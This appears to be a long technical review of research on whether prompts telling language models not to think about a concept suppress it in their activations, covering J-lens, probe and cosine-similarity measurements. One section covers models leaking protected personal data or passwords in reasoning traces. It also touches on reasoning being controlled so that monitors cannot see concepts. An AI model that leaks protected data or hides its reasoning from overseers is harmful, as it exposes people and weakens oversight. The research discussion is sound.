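In those two tasks, calling a concept irrelevant kept it out of the J-space better than merely mentioning it or prohibiting it, but leaving it out of the prompt worked best. The prohibition showed the weak white-bear effect but not the strong one, since it didn't help much, although it was no worse than a bare mention.

Most people will have read about this research in Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The summary describes an instruction not to think about something and compares the result with the white bear effect, but it doesn't mention that a different wording worked better.

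If a topic such as a competitor would never come up unless the developer's prompt raised it, a line calling it irrelevant would put it into the model's activations for no benefit. If the prompt has to name the competitor, the results favour calling it irrelevant over telling the model not to think about it.

It is less clear what happens with the student who pastes in a document and adds that the second chapter doesn't matter. In the experiment, the irrelevance statement replaced the bare mention, whereas the student's instruction would add one more mention to a whole chapter of them. It might weaken the effect of the whole chapter, or it might only offset the effect of naming the chapter again. To find out, someone would have to put the same passage about citrus fruit in two prompts and add the irrelevance statement to one of them.

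There is also some doubt about which wording produced the effect. Gurnee and colleagues call this group of prompts the "ignore" condition. In the main part of the paper they describe it as telling the model to "ignore X", which is an order, but the example they give in the appendix, "X is irrelevant to this task", is a statement of fact. The published averages combine several phrasings, so they don't show whether "Ignore citrus fruits" would work as well as "Citrus fruits are irrelevant".

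### What reviewers made of the method

Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on the research. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) mostly discusses what the J-space implies about consciousness, but it also discusses how well the J-lens works.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory, call the averaging step "the conceptual heart of the method". In their view, it separates what the model is ready to report from what only affects its output in one context. They are less sure about the figure of 25 active concepts, because the lens reads out tokens and several of the 25 may be facets of one thing, as "orange", "lemon" and "fruit" are. This redundancy could also affect the copying task. If only the top word counts, a concept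 may be missed because a closely related word ranks above it.

Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, raise a more basic problem. Even if a model has a set of representations that it uses for reasoning and report, there is no reason for these to match the tokens in its vocabulary exactly. The vocabulary may have separate entries for "Dog", "DOG" and "dog" but none for a sheepdog, or for a dog as the one biting rather than the one bitten. Butlin and colleagues therefore regard the J-space as an approximation to the representations the model actually uses.

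The J-lens could miss a concept that has changed form, which could affect the irrelevance result. A model might represent citrus fruit marked as irrelevant along a somewhat different direction from citrus fruit alone. The word "orange" would then rank lower even though the model still represented citrus fruit as strongly as before. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but the four-wording comparison uses only the J-lens, so it can't rule this out. A conventional probe on the same prompts would be a useful check.

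Neel Nanda, who leads work on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models have a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives access to some of it. But in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) he calls the lens's averaging "a crude approach" that will find noisy directions, miss some concepts and produce false positives. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

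False positives are probably not a serious problem for this comparison, because the lens detected citrus fruit at a rate of about zero on prompts that never mentioned it. Missed concepts are more of a worry, since a miss looks the same as successful suppression.

Nanda was also surprised that the instructions worked at all, and in particular that a concept was more prominent when the model was told to think about it than when it was told not to. He writes that he has no good explanation of the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues don't offer one either, and say they have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

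### One developer, single words and a copied sentence

All three models in the comparison come from Anthropic and are older than the Claude 5 models that developers now use. They may share some feature of their training that makes them respond to the word "irrelevant". Other researchers can check this, because Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of language models, provides ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models. Nanda's team has reported "moderate success" in reproducing the effect of instructions on one of them, Qwen 3.6 27B, but has not said whether it tried irrelevance statements.

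The J-lens can only show single tokens, which rules out many of the topics that people most want to suppress. In a test scenario involving blackmail, it could only show the fragment "black", and for photosynthesis it showed "phot". Most company names, medical conditions and legal matters would have the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues built an extended version, the template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to it and averaged the model's activations at the point where the word would come next. They present this as a proof of concept and didn't use it to compare the four wordings.

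The copying task is also unusually favourable to an irrelevance statement, because the statement is true. Citrus fruit has no bearing on a sentence about a painting, and the rest of the prompt makes that clear. But developers often want to suppress topics that are relevant to the conversation. If a customer asks how two products compare, a system prompt that calls the rival product irrelevant is wrong, and a capable model may well discount it. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test statements like this.

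A correct copy never contains the word "orange", so the experiment also can't show whether calling the concept irrelevant would keep the word out of a reply where it would fit.

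## The view that a prohibition stops the word but not the concept

Ramnauth and Scassellati tested prohibitions on replies where the forbidden word would fit. They asked for a description of an arctic environment, which would be likely to include a polar bear, and added an instruction not to mention one.

On this view, an instruction to ignore a topic controls the model's text better than its activations. The model leaves the word out, but the concept can still be recovered from its activations and slightly influences what it writes. If so, a developer who checks only the replies can't tell whether the model has dropped a topic or is just avoiding its name.

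### Did the prohibition stop the word?

The experiment covered 17 concepts, including weapons, self-harm, fraud and other topics that a developer might want to keep out of a reply. Ramnauth and Scassellati wrote 136 contexts, such as "Describe an arctic environment", and gave each one five endings, for a total of 680 prompts. They ran these on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and scored how close each answer was in meaning to the concept.

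| Added to "Describe an arctic environment" | Answers naming the concept | Similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| "Include white bear in the description." | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| "Do not mention white bear." | 0% | 0.284 |
| "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." | 0% | 0.282 |
| "Do not mention flowers." | 12.3% | 0.299 |

The model brought up the concept in one answer in ten when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when the prompt forbade it. On these figures, the prohibition had the opposite effect from the one people fear, which is that it will lead the model to use the word.

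But the zero may result from how the answers were selected. Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded answers naming the forbidden concept from their analyses of the prohibitions, because they wanted to study what happens inside a model that has obeyed. They report 408 answers for each of the other three prompts, but only 375 for the direct prohibition and 380 for the paraphrased one. If the 33 answers missing from the direct prohibition and the 28 missing from the paraphrase all named the concept, the true rates are about 8% and 7%. The direct prohibition would then have worked about as well as saying nothing, since the difference between 33 answers and 41 could easily be due to chance.

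Even in that case, the prohibition did not lead to extra mentions of the concept, although Mann and colleagues found that a forbidden word was more probable soon after the prohibition than much later. Llama named the concept in fewer than half of its answers when the prompt asked for it, so it follows requests too loosely to be a demanding test of whether prohibitions can work.

### Does the concept still shape the text?

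The similarity scores are the evidence that a forbidden concept influences the answer without appearing in it. Answers written under the direct prohibition scored 0.012 higher for similarity to the concept than answers to the prompt that never mentioned it (95% interval 0.003 to 0.021). The effect is small (Cohen's *d* = 0.23, or about a quarter of a standard deviation). Asking for the concept raised the score by 0.120, ten times as much.

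The last row of the table makes this shift hard to interpret. Telling the model not to mention flowers moved its answers about 0.024 closer to the original concept, twice as far as forbidding that concept did. It isn't obvious why a ban on flowers would bring a description of the Arctic closer to the concept of a polar bear. But the flower prompt is arguably the better control because it is also a prohibition, and forbidding the concept left the text slightly further from the concept than forbidding flowers did.

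The exclusions also complicate this comparison. Answers that named the concept stayed in the flower group but not in the prohibition group, which would lower the prohibition's score. They also stayed in the group with no mention, so the drift of 0.012 might have been larger without the exclusions. Scoring only the answers that avoid the concept, in every group, would show which effect matters more.

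The drift was strongest for knives, passwords and self-harm. When the prompt forbade the term "self-harm", the answers often turned to crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret these themes as a sign that the concept persists. But a person writing on the same subject without the term would probably choose the same themes, because they fit the context. If a developer wants to exclude the whole subject, the fault lies in the instruction, which prohibited only the term.

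### What the probes found

The case that the concept remains inside the model depends mainly on probes, classifiers that score near 1 when activations look like those from text about the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati fitted probes at every layer, and these classified about 80% of held-out examples correctly. They then applied the probes to the five kinds of prompt, averaging the activations over different sets of tokens. The table gives the layer at which the direct prohibition differed most from no mention.

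| Tokens averaged | Layer | No mention | Request to include | Prohibition | Paraphrased prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's name | 4 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| The whole prompt | 1 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| The last token only | 3 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

At these early layers the prohibition scores at least as high as the request, but at deeper layers the request usually scores higher. At layer 16, for example, the probe on the concept's name gives 0.90 for the request, 0.83 for the prohibition and 0.26 for no mention. The prohibition's score is therefore much closer to the request's than to the score for no mention.

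### Is the probe just reading the forbidden word?

The prompt "Do not mention white bear" contains the words "white bear", so a probe that averages over the prompt will detect the concept regardless of what the model does with the instruction.

Layer 0 holds the starting vectors for the tokens, before any attention, so the vector for "bear" is the same whether the words before it are "Include white" or "Do not mention white". At this layer, the probe on the concept's name gives 0.802 for both prompts, against 0.219 when the concept isn't mentioned. Most of the gap between prohibiting a concept and not mentioning it therefore exists before the model has processed the instruction.

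The later layers add a small difference between the request and the prohibition. Among the layers for which Ramnauth and Scassellati print scores, this difference peaks at 0.074 at layer 12 and shrinks to 0.024 by the last layer. So "do not" barely changes how the model encodes the words it applies to. This finding is more modest than the claim that the model continues to represent the concept while it writes.

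The scores for the last token have a similar problem. The request to include a white bear scored slightly lower there than a prompt with no bear in it, which makes little sense if the probe measures how active the concept of a bear is in the model. Word order is the likely reason. In the early layers, a token mostly reflects itself and its neighbours, and "Do not mention white bear." ends with the name, while "Include white bear in the description." ends with "description".

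The deeper layers at the last token are more informative, because the model starts its answer from that token. In those layers, the score stayed high under a request but faded under a prohibition, starting after the first few layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model activates the concept while it parses the instruction, then weakens it to prepare for an answer without it. If they are right, a prohibition does weaken the concept at the position that matters most for the answer. But the score could also have faded because the influence of the neighbouring word wore off, and the probes can't distinguish between these explanations.

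### How far the paraphrase answers the objection

Ramnauth and Scassellati anticipated the objection and included the prompt that forbids "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". Since it never names the bear, a high score can't come from the name. They ran this version on two more open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and averaged the scores over layers:

| Model | No mention | Paraphrased prohibition | Request by name |
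|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

In all three models, the concept was easier to recover in the early and late layers than in the middle ones.

This rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which the probe only recognises the token "bear". But any competent reader can still tell which animal the description means, and the probe may be responding to the description as it did to the name. Isolating the effect of the prohibition would require the same description without it, such as "Include a large white mammal living in arctic regions". None of the five prompts does this. The request both names the bear and asks for it, so comparing it with the prohibition can't show how much of the difference between 0.55 and 0.77 comes from the word "not".

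The copying task avoids the problem because Gurnee and colleagues took their J-lens readings on the copied sentence, which doesn't mention fruit. There too, the concept was about as present after a prohibition as after a bare mention. This supports the view better than the probe results do, but it comes from different models and doesn't show whether a prohibition keeps a word out of a reply.

### Attention to the forbidden word

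A concept could be recoverable from the prompt without the model using it, so Ramnauth and Scassellati measured how much of Llama's attention went to the tokens naming the concept. They expected a prohibition to draw more attention to those tokens than a request would, but it drew slightly less, about 1.0% of the total compared with 1.2% for a request.

Some attention heads instead attended more to the concept's name under a prohibition. One head in layer 14 gave it nearly 7 percentage points more of its attention, and the ten heads with the largest increases were all in layers 8 to 15. These heads might track what the model must avoid. Mann and colleagues found their strongest suppressing and amplifying heads at similar depths in a closely related Llama model, though nobody has shown that they are the same heads.

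Word order could again explain part of this. The prohibition puts the name at the end of the prompt, so a head that attends more to recent nouns would attend to the name more in the prohibition than in the request.

The comparison with "Do not mention flowers" was meant to separate attention to this concept from the effect of any prohibition. It showed no clear difference when averaged over heads, and it used only seven pairs of prompts, presumably because a prompt about flowers seldom contains the name of the other concept. The same head in layer 14 ranked first, with a *p*-value of 0.006. Llama has 1,024 heads, so about six would reach that level by chance if Ramnauth and Scassellati tested them all. But three of the top five heads were also among the top ten in the first comparison, which makes pure chance less likely.

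They state that attention doesn't establish cause, and that none of their experiments shows whether the persisting concept helps the model obey, hinders it or has no effect.

### Removing the concept makes avoidance fail

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by intervening on Claude's activations in the experiment with the croissants, the Louvre and the iron tower. Claude had to name either the country the sentence described or one it did *not* describe. The design comes from psychology, where researchers take the ability to avoid a primed answer as a sign of conscious processing, because people can give a primed answer without being aware of the prime.

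Claude was good at both tasks on the 63 items, giving the implied answer a probability of at least 85% when the question asked for it and at most 15% when the question ruled it out. The researchers then removed the J-lens direction for that answer at one of two depths:

| Where they removed "France" | Naming the country | Avoiding the country |
|---|---|---|
| 38% to 54% of the way through the layers | Almost unchanged | Failures rose about fivefold |
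| 75% to 92% of the way through | Less likely to say "France" | Even less likely to say "France" |

The result in the late layers fits the view that the direction there promotes output of the word. Removing this direction makes the model output "France" less often, whether or not it should.

Surprisingly, removing "France" from the activations in the early layers made the model *more* likely to say it when it was supposed to say something else. A plausible explanation is that the later layers use the early representation to identify which answer to avoid. Without it, the croissants and the tower would still point to France, but nothing would suppress that answer. As a check, Gurnee and colleagues disturbed the activations equally strongly along the direction for a different answer of the same kind, which had a much smaller effect.

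A high reading under a prohibition may therefore not mean that the instruction failed. Ramnauth and Scassellati present the recoverable concept as a gap between what a model does and what it represents, and worry that a cleverly worded prompt could bring the concept back out. But they also suggest that a model may have to keep the concept available to check its own text against it, much as the monitor in Wegner's theory has to stay sensitive to white bears. The French example supports this second interpretation, at least for the early workspace layers, where a strong representation of the forbidden concept may be part of how the model obeys. Erasing the concept from those layers to enforce a prohibition might make the model worse at following it.

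It is unclear how far this extends to ordinary prohibitions. The experiment asked for one-word answers and included only items that Claude already handled well. The excluded country was also implied rather than named, so the model had to work it out before avoiding it. If a prompt says "do not mention France", later layers can retrieve the word from the prompt through attention, so removing the early representation might do less damage.

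### Words that appear when suppression fails

When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about something while it copied a sentence, "damn" and words beginning with "fail" appeared in the J-lens on most trials. One interpretation is that a model that checks itself against a forbidden concept might also register when the check fails. None of these words appeared in Claude's output, since it copied the sentence perfectly on every trial.

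The forbidden concept surfaced in the base model about as reliably as in the finished assistant, but the "fail" words were much rarer in the base model. So failing to suppress the concept isn't enough to produce those words, and something the model acquired in its training as an assistant must contribute.

Claude may have learned to notice its lapses. It may equally have learned to associate being told not to think about something with failing at it, as usually happens in stories about such instructions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the concept surfaced on nearly every trial, leaving almost no successes to compare with the failures. Anthropic still writes, in its summary for general readers, that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails".

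Unspoken reactions also occur when no topic is forbidden. In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues made Claude's reply begin by choosing an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" became more prominent in the J-lens, yet Claude went on to argue for the rejected option in 88% of cases and never argued for the one it had preferred.

### Forbidden content in written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A forbidden concept can appear in this text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, without appearing in the answer, and researchers can search the trace for it without using probes. However, because the model also writes the trace, an instruction can cover that text too.

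Models obey such instructions poorly. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* describes a test in which models were told, for example, to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions only 5% of the time. The paper presents this as cautiously good news, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily hide misbehaviour from people who read that reasoning.

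Private information is a more practical case. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, gave models the profile of an invented person and asked whether to share a particular detail in a particular situation, such as the person's age when booking a restaurant. They told the models to use placeholders for private details in their reasoning. Across eight reasoning models, placeholders appeared in only 0.2% to 5.4% of reasoning traces, and real details in 19% to 78%. The models revealed private details much less often in their answers. DeepSeek-R1 wrote private details in about half of its traces, but in its answers it withheld what it should have in 95% of cases.

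In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) measured the effect of explicitly banning personal data from the model's reasoning. The system prompt contained records for three invented people and a rule against giving anyone another person's data. A second version of the rule added "Do not repeat any personal data in your reasoning either". The table gives the share of replies that revealed a protected record.

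| Model | In the answer | Only in the reasoning | Only in the reasoning, with the added ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 5% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% | 17% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 23% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 50% |

Olmo 3.1 32B Think fits the view almost perfectly, because a protected record appeared in half of its reasoning traces but hardly ever in an answer. Apertus 8B doesn't fit it at all, since the rule failed to keep the records out of most of its answers. Its figure in the second column is low only because so few of its answers were free of the records. Gemma 4 31B mostly kept the records out of both its answers and its reasoning, so a gap between the two isn't inevitable.

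The added ban didn't significantly lower the rate in any model. The only significant change was a rise from 13% to 17% in Olmo 3 7B Think. This is weak evidence of a white bear effect, because it is one result out of seven and the rate would also rise if the ban kept the topic out of some answers without changing the reasoning.

*Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password in its answers to users who lacked permission, but that the password often appeared in the summary of its reasoning.

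### Why the reasoning contains what the answer leaves out

Green and colleagues compare these leaks to being told not to picture a pink elephant. They examined 100 traces with leaks and classified about three quarters of the leaks as plain recollection, in which the model writes down the detail itself, as in "The user's age is 34". But they had no matching prompts without the instruction, so their figures can't show that the instruction made leaks more frequent. A simpler explanation is that the model retrieved the user's age because the question was about it.

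A control from Otroshi Shahreza is evidence against the idea that the rule itself makes models reproduce protected records. The rule and the records stayed in the prompt, but the user asked about something unrelated to anyone's data, such as opening hours or a deadline. Six of the seven models reproduced a protected record in 7% of replies or fewer. If the rule were the cause, the records should have appeared in these replies too. Olmo 3 7B Think was the exception, at up to 32%.

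Looking up private details seems to help the models. Green and colleagues let models finish their reasoning, replaced every private detail in it with a placeholder, and then had the models answer. The answers became about 3 percentage points more private on average, but the models' rate of sharing details they were supposed to share fell by 8 points. In another test, they made three models reason for six times as long. The percentage of reasoning traces containing private details rose by 12 points, yet the answers became 10 points more private. The longer reasoning also made two of the models more reluctant to share details that were appropriate to share.

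Information a model considers in its reasoning can affect its answer even if the answer never states it. Otroshi Shahreza found that Qwen3 32B refused to say whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis for 75% of the people who had one, but for only 25% of those who didn't. Most of the others got a plain "no". Anyone who noticed the pattern could take a refusal as evidence of a diagnosis. The records in each pair were identical except for the diagnosis, so this is a clearer case of a forbidden concept shaping the output than the drift of 0.012.

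In Green and colleagues' study, models also carried on reasoning in their answers about 5.6% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder correctly and refused to give the user's age, but then started reasoning again in the answer and wrote that the user was 41.

*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) attributes the leaks to poor instruction following within the reasoning in general, so they may not be specific to prohibitions. It points out that people usually design instructions for models with the final answer in mind. It proposes training on reasoning traces that another model has rewritten to follow an instruction. That instruction may concern the style of reasoning and be unrelated to privacy. Such training could teach a model to keep a name out of its reasoning, but the concept might not fade from its activations, and readers could no longer tell from the trace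 whether it had.

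## Why measurements of the same instruction disagree

All three views assume that a prohibition leaves the concept partly active inside the model. Experiments on Claude support this. But when other researchers repeated one of those experiments on open models in 2026, "Don't think about X" left very little of X in the activations. Differences in the models or in the measurement methods could explain the disagreement.

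### Aquariums in Claude

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told several Claude models to write out a sentence and added either "Think about aquariums while you write the sentence" or the same instruction with "Don't" in front. The copying task with citrus fruit is a later version of this experiment. Lindsey didn't use the J-lens, but measured how closely the activation $h$ at each token of the reply pointed in the direction of the concept vector $c$ for aquariums:

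$$\cos(h, c) = \frac{h \cdot c}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

This number, the cosine similarity, is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

When Claude Opus 4.1 was told to think about aquariums, the reading for that concept about two thirds of the way through the layers was high on certain tokens. When it was told not to, the reading was lower but still slightly above zero. Lindsey then averaged over many words and sentences and found that every Claude model represented a concept more strongly when told to think about it, and that most still represented it above the baseline when told not to.

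Incentives worked about as well as instructions. The concept was stronger when the prompt said "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" than when it threatened punishment. But when Lindsey put the word into a positive or negative statement, such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", the gap between the two versions shrank or vanished. So the sentence has to tell the model what to do or give it a reason to do it, because a "not" near the word isn't enough to weaken the concept.

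Unlike the no-mention baseline in the copying task, Lindsey's baseline comes from the vectors for unrelated words, measured on the same activations. A reading above this baseline shows that Claude represents aquariums more strongly than a random topic while it copies the sentence, but doesn't directly show how strongly Claude would have represented aquariums if the prompt had never named them.

### The same instruction in open models

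A replication on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, added the no-mention baseline, a prompt that never names the concept. It used 50 concepts and 50 sentences and produced 5,050 replies. The focus instruction raised the concept, but by less than in Claude. The prohibition left it barely above the baseline, with a gap at most a tenth as large as the focus instruction's.

In four of 2,500 replies, Gemma avoided the forbidden concept by miscopying the sentence. When it had to copy "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" without thinking about bread, it wrote "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment." Under the focus instruction, Gemma miscopied 712 of 2,500 sentences, usually because it worked the concept into them. The analysis left out all miscopied sentences. The focus instruction probably had the most effect on the sentences miscopied under it, so the true gap between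 the two instructions may be larger than reported.

Another replication covered 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The gap between "think" and "don't think" appeared in all of them and showed no clear trend with size. Under "don't think", the concept's measured level was near the baseline, though often slightly above it.

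These researchers also tried wordings from the copying task, including "X is irrelevant to this task" and "Whatever you do, do not think about X". These gave no more control over the concept than Lindsey's plain instructions. In Claude, however, the irrelevance statement had been the only wording to push a concept well below its level when the prompt merely mentioned it.

### Turning a concept up and down

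The largest study is by Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, who ran the task on 25 open models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. They express each effect in units of the model's normal variation between sentences:

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean reading with the instruction} - \text{mean reading with no mention}}{\text{standard deviation with no mention}}$$

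They averaged this over ten concepts, such as bread and denim, and reported the layer where the instruction worked best. They also asked each model to think about a concept "at intensity 1 out of 4", did the same for 2, 3 and 4, and checked whether the four readings came out in the right order. A rank correlation of 1 means the readings were always in the right order. The table shows six of the models.

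| Model | Rise when told to think | Fall when told not to | Order of the four intensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3-Coder 480B | 10.93 | −0.35 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.52 | −0.30 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Both movements are measured from the no-mention baseline, so a negative number in the third column means the concept stayed above that baseline despite the prohibition. For most models the number is close to zero. Gemma 4 31B is unusual because forbidding a concept pushed it well below the baseline, the reverse of a white-bear effect.

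Most models could follow the numbered scale, although the score reflects only the order of the readings, not the size of the steps. Words were less reliable than numbers. "Think intensely about bread" raised the concept more than plain "think about" did in some models, but left it weaker in Mistral Small 3.1 24B.

GPT-OSS 20B hardly responded to instructions in either direction, which suggests that naming a concept in the prompt may have little effect on this model's later activations, whatever the instruction. This could explain why Mann and colleagues found almost no rebound in the same model, a result that had looked like unusually good suppression. The model also writes some reasoning before it copies the sentence, which may weaken the prompt's influence.

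Kowalski and colleagues also came close to testing mental load, which makes thought suppression backfire in people. They gave Gemma 3 27B increasingly hard algebra problems while telling it to think about a concept. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, but the concept mostly stayed elevated, and it's unclear from the data whether it declined at all. They never told the model to avoid the concept, so it is still unknown whether harder problems would make a concept return after the model is told not to think about it.

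### Reading the prompt or the reply

Studies disagree partly because they measure at different points in the text. Ramnauth and Scassellati averaged their probes over the prompt, which names or describes the forbidden concept, whereas the copying studies use only the tokens of the copied sentence. A model can fully encode "bread" while processing "don't think about bread" and have little trace of it a few words later.

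This can't explain why Claude differs from Gemma, since Lindsey took measurements from the reply too. But the position within the reply also matters. Lindsey saw the concept spike on particular tokens with no obvious pattern in which ones, whereas the open models did show a pattern. Kowalski and colleagues found that the concept was strongest on punctuation and on words like "the", both when they asked for it and in what remained of it after they forbade it. In the Gemma replication, the spikes fell on words like "the", "of" and "in".

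There are two proposed explanations for the high readings on function words and punctuation. One is that the activation at each token is used to predict the next token, and a model might predict "blood" as a possible next word after "They watched the" but not after "They watched the sunset". Kowalski and colleagues suggest instead that a comma or a "the" carries so little information that its activation has room to represent something else. The high readings on punctuation fit the second explanation better, because a noun like "bread" seldom follows a full stop. Under either explanation, a forbidden concept would look more persistent in a sentence with many short function words than in one made mostly of nouns and verbs.

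The choice of layer can also reverse a result. In Opus 4.1 the concept faded to the baseline by the last layer, but in the Claude 3 models it stayed above the baseline to the end. Someone who measured only the last layer would conclude that Opus 4.1 had no trace of the concept under either instruction. Among the 14 open models, the largest Qwen3 models showed the clearest fading, although in Qwen3-14B "mirrors" faded and "denim" did not. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models still had a high probability of copying the sentence correctly even when the concept remained in the last layer.

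### Mean or maximum

If a concept the model was told to ignore is active on only one token of a sentence, averaging over the sentence makes it look suppressed, while taking the highest reading makes it look active.

The Gemma replication provides figures for both. Besides concept vectors, it used a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. When the prompt told the model to think about blood, the description of one token in a sentence about a sunset included "a crimson stain". When the prompt told it not to, the description of the same token was about a sentence-completion exercise or a grammar lesson, as it was when the prompt never mentioned blood. Another language model scored every description from 0 to 100 for how clearly it referred to the concept, across eight concepts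 and 16 sentences.

| Prompt | Average over all tokens | Average of each reply's highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Focus instruction | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Prohibition | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| No mention | 0.04 | 0.2 |

To compare the columns, we can ask how much of the focus instruction's effect remains under the prohibition:

$$\frac{1.2 - 0.04}{54.4 - 0.04} \approx 2\% \qquad\qquad \frac{10.3 - 0.2}{91.4 - 0.2} \approx 11\%$$

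The prohibition removes 98% of the effect when measured by the average and 89% when measured by the maximum, so the maximum shows about five times as much remaining. Compared with no mention, the prohibition makes the score 30 times as high by the average and about 50 times as high by the maximum. One researcher could report that suppression is nearly complete, and another could report from the same replies that forbidding a concept raises its score fiftyfold. Both would be correct, although the fiftyfold increase is from almost nothing to about 10 points out of 100.

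The two columns are consistent with brief spikes. In a ten-token reply, one token at 10.3 and nine at 0.2 would average 1.2. But an average maximum of 10.3 could arise in at least two ways: every reply might contain one faint hint of the concept, or about one reply in nine might contain a token that scores over 90 while the others contain nothing. Counting the replies in which the concept clearly appears would give about zero in the first case and 11% in the second.

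The J-lens experiments with citrus fruit used a rule of that kind, counting the concept as present in a trial if any of about 250 readings showed it. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of showing the concept, it would count as present in $1 - 0.99^{250} \approx 92\%$ of trials. Real readings aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a concept could still be absent from almost all readings and count as present in most trials.

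The definition of a hit matters too. When Kowalski and colleagues applied a natural language autoencoder to Gemma 3 27B, its description mentioned the concept on 32% of trials under the focus instruction and on none of 500 under the prohibition. In the replication with the scoring model, every reply under the focus instruction had at least one token that clearly expressed the concept. One reason is that a reply can express a concept without naming it, as "a crimson stain" does for blood.

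The choice between mean and maximum doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Lindsey averaged over tokens and still found traces of the forbidden concept in most Claude models. Even using the maximum, Gemma's forbidden concepts scored far below the ones it was told to think about, whereas in Claude the J-lens detected the two at much more similar rates.

### Direction or length

Cosine similarity ignores how long the activation vector is. Kowalski and colleagues instead use the projection, which multiplies the two together:

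$$\text{projection} = \lVert h \rVert \times \cos(h, c)$$

Cosine and projection can give different results. In a made-up example, one activation has length 100 and a cosine of 0.020, and another has length 80 and a cosine of 0.025. The concept is 25% stronger in the second by cosine, but equally strong in both by projection, at 2.0.

In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the cosine stayed above the no-mention baseline under the prohibition, which looks like a weak white-bear effect. But the activation vectors also became shorter, so the projection was closer to the baseline. A researcher using cosine, as Lindsey did, would find more of the topic left in this model than one using projection.

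It isn't obvious which of the two is right. Transformers usually rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, so later layers respond mainly to its direction, which favours cosine. But each layer adds its update to the unscaled vector, so the same update turns a short vector further than a long one. Later layers may therefore overwrite a concept more easily in a shorter activation.

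Cosine has another problem in the Gemma 3 family, where a few very large numbers in each activation dominate it and can hide everything else. In the study of 14 models, the results for Gemma were noisy until the researchers subtracted the average activation over prompts that mentioned no concept.

The concept vector can also be poor. In the replication on Gemma 3 27B, the vector made by Lindsey's method barely distinguished unrelated text from text about a concept that didn't name it. A vector made from the concept's own tokens in four short sentences did better and generally showed larger effects. The prohibition looked nearly complete with both vectors, so the choice of vector affects the size of the result more than its direction.

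### The most favourable layer

For each model, Kowalski and colleagues report the fall at the layer where the prohibition lowered the concept most. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do. But instructions of this kind usually have little effect in the first half of the network, so a model could score about zero at an early layer even if the forbidden concept were well above the baseline in later layers.

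We know this didn't happen with Gemma 3 27B because Kowalski and colleagues show its scores at every depth, and the scores under the prohibition stay close to the baseline throughout. For models where they give only the best layer, a score near zero is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks.

Negative scores are more informative. Qwen 3-Coder scored −0.35 at its most favourable layer, so the concept was on average at least 0.35 standard deviations above the baseline at every layer measured. Six of the 25 models had negative scores, but only Qwen 3-Coder and Qwen 3 235B were below −0.2. These two show a weak white-bear effect, much smaller than the rise of 5 to 11 standard deviations that the focus instruction produced in them.

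The citrus fruit experiment selects in the opposite direction, using the layer and position where the concept appears most strongly. Two teams using these different rules on the same activations could disagree about whether the prohibition had worked.

### Inside or outside the J-space

Researchers may also be measuring different parts of the representation. In Claude, the J-space holds only 6 to 7% of the variance of a typical concept vector.

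We can work out what this implies for a concept vector $c$. Split it into a J-space part $c_J$ and a remainder $c_R$ at right angles to it, and suppose that an activation contains the first part with strength $s$ and the second with strength $r$. Its projection on the concept vector is then

$$\frac{s \lVert c_J \rVert^2 + r \lVert c_R \rVert^2}{\lVert c \rVert} \approx (0.065\,s + 0.935\,r)\,\lVert c \rVert$$

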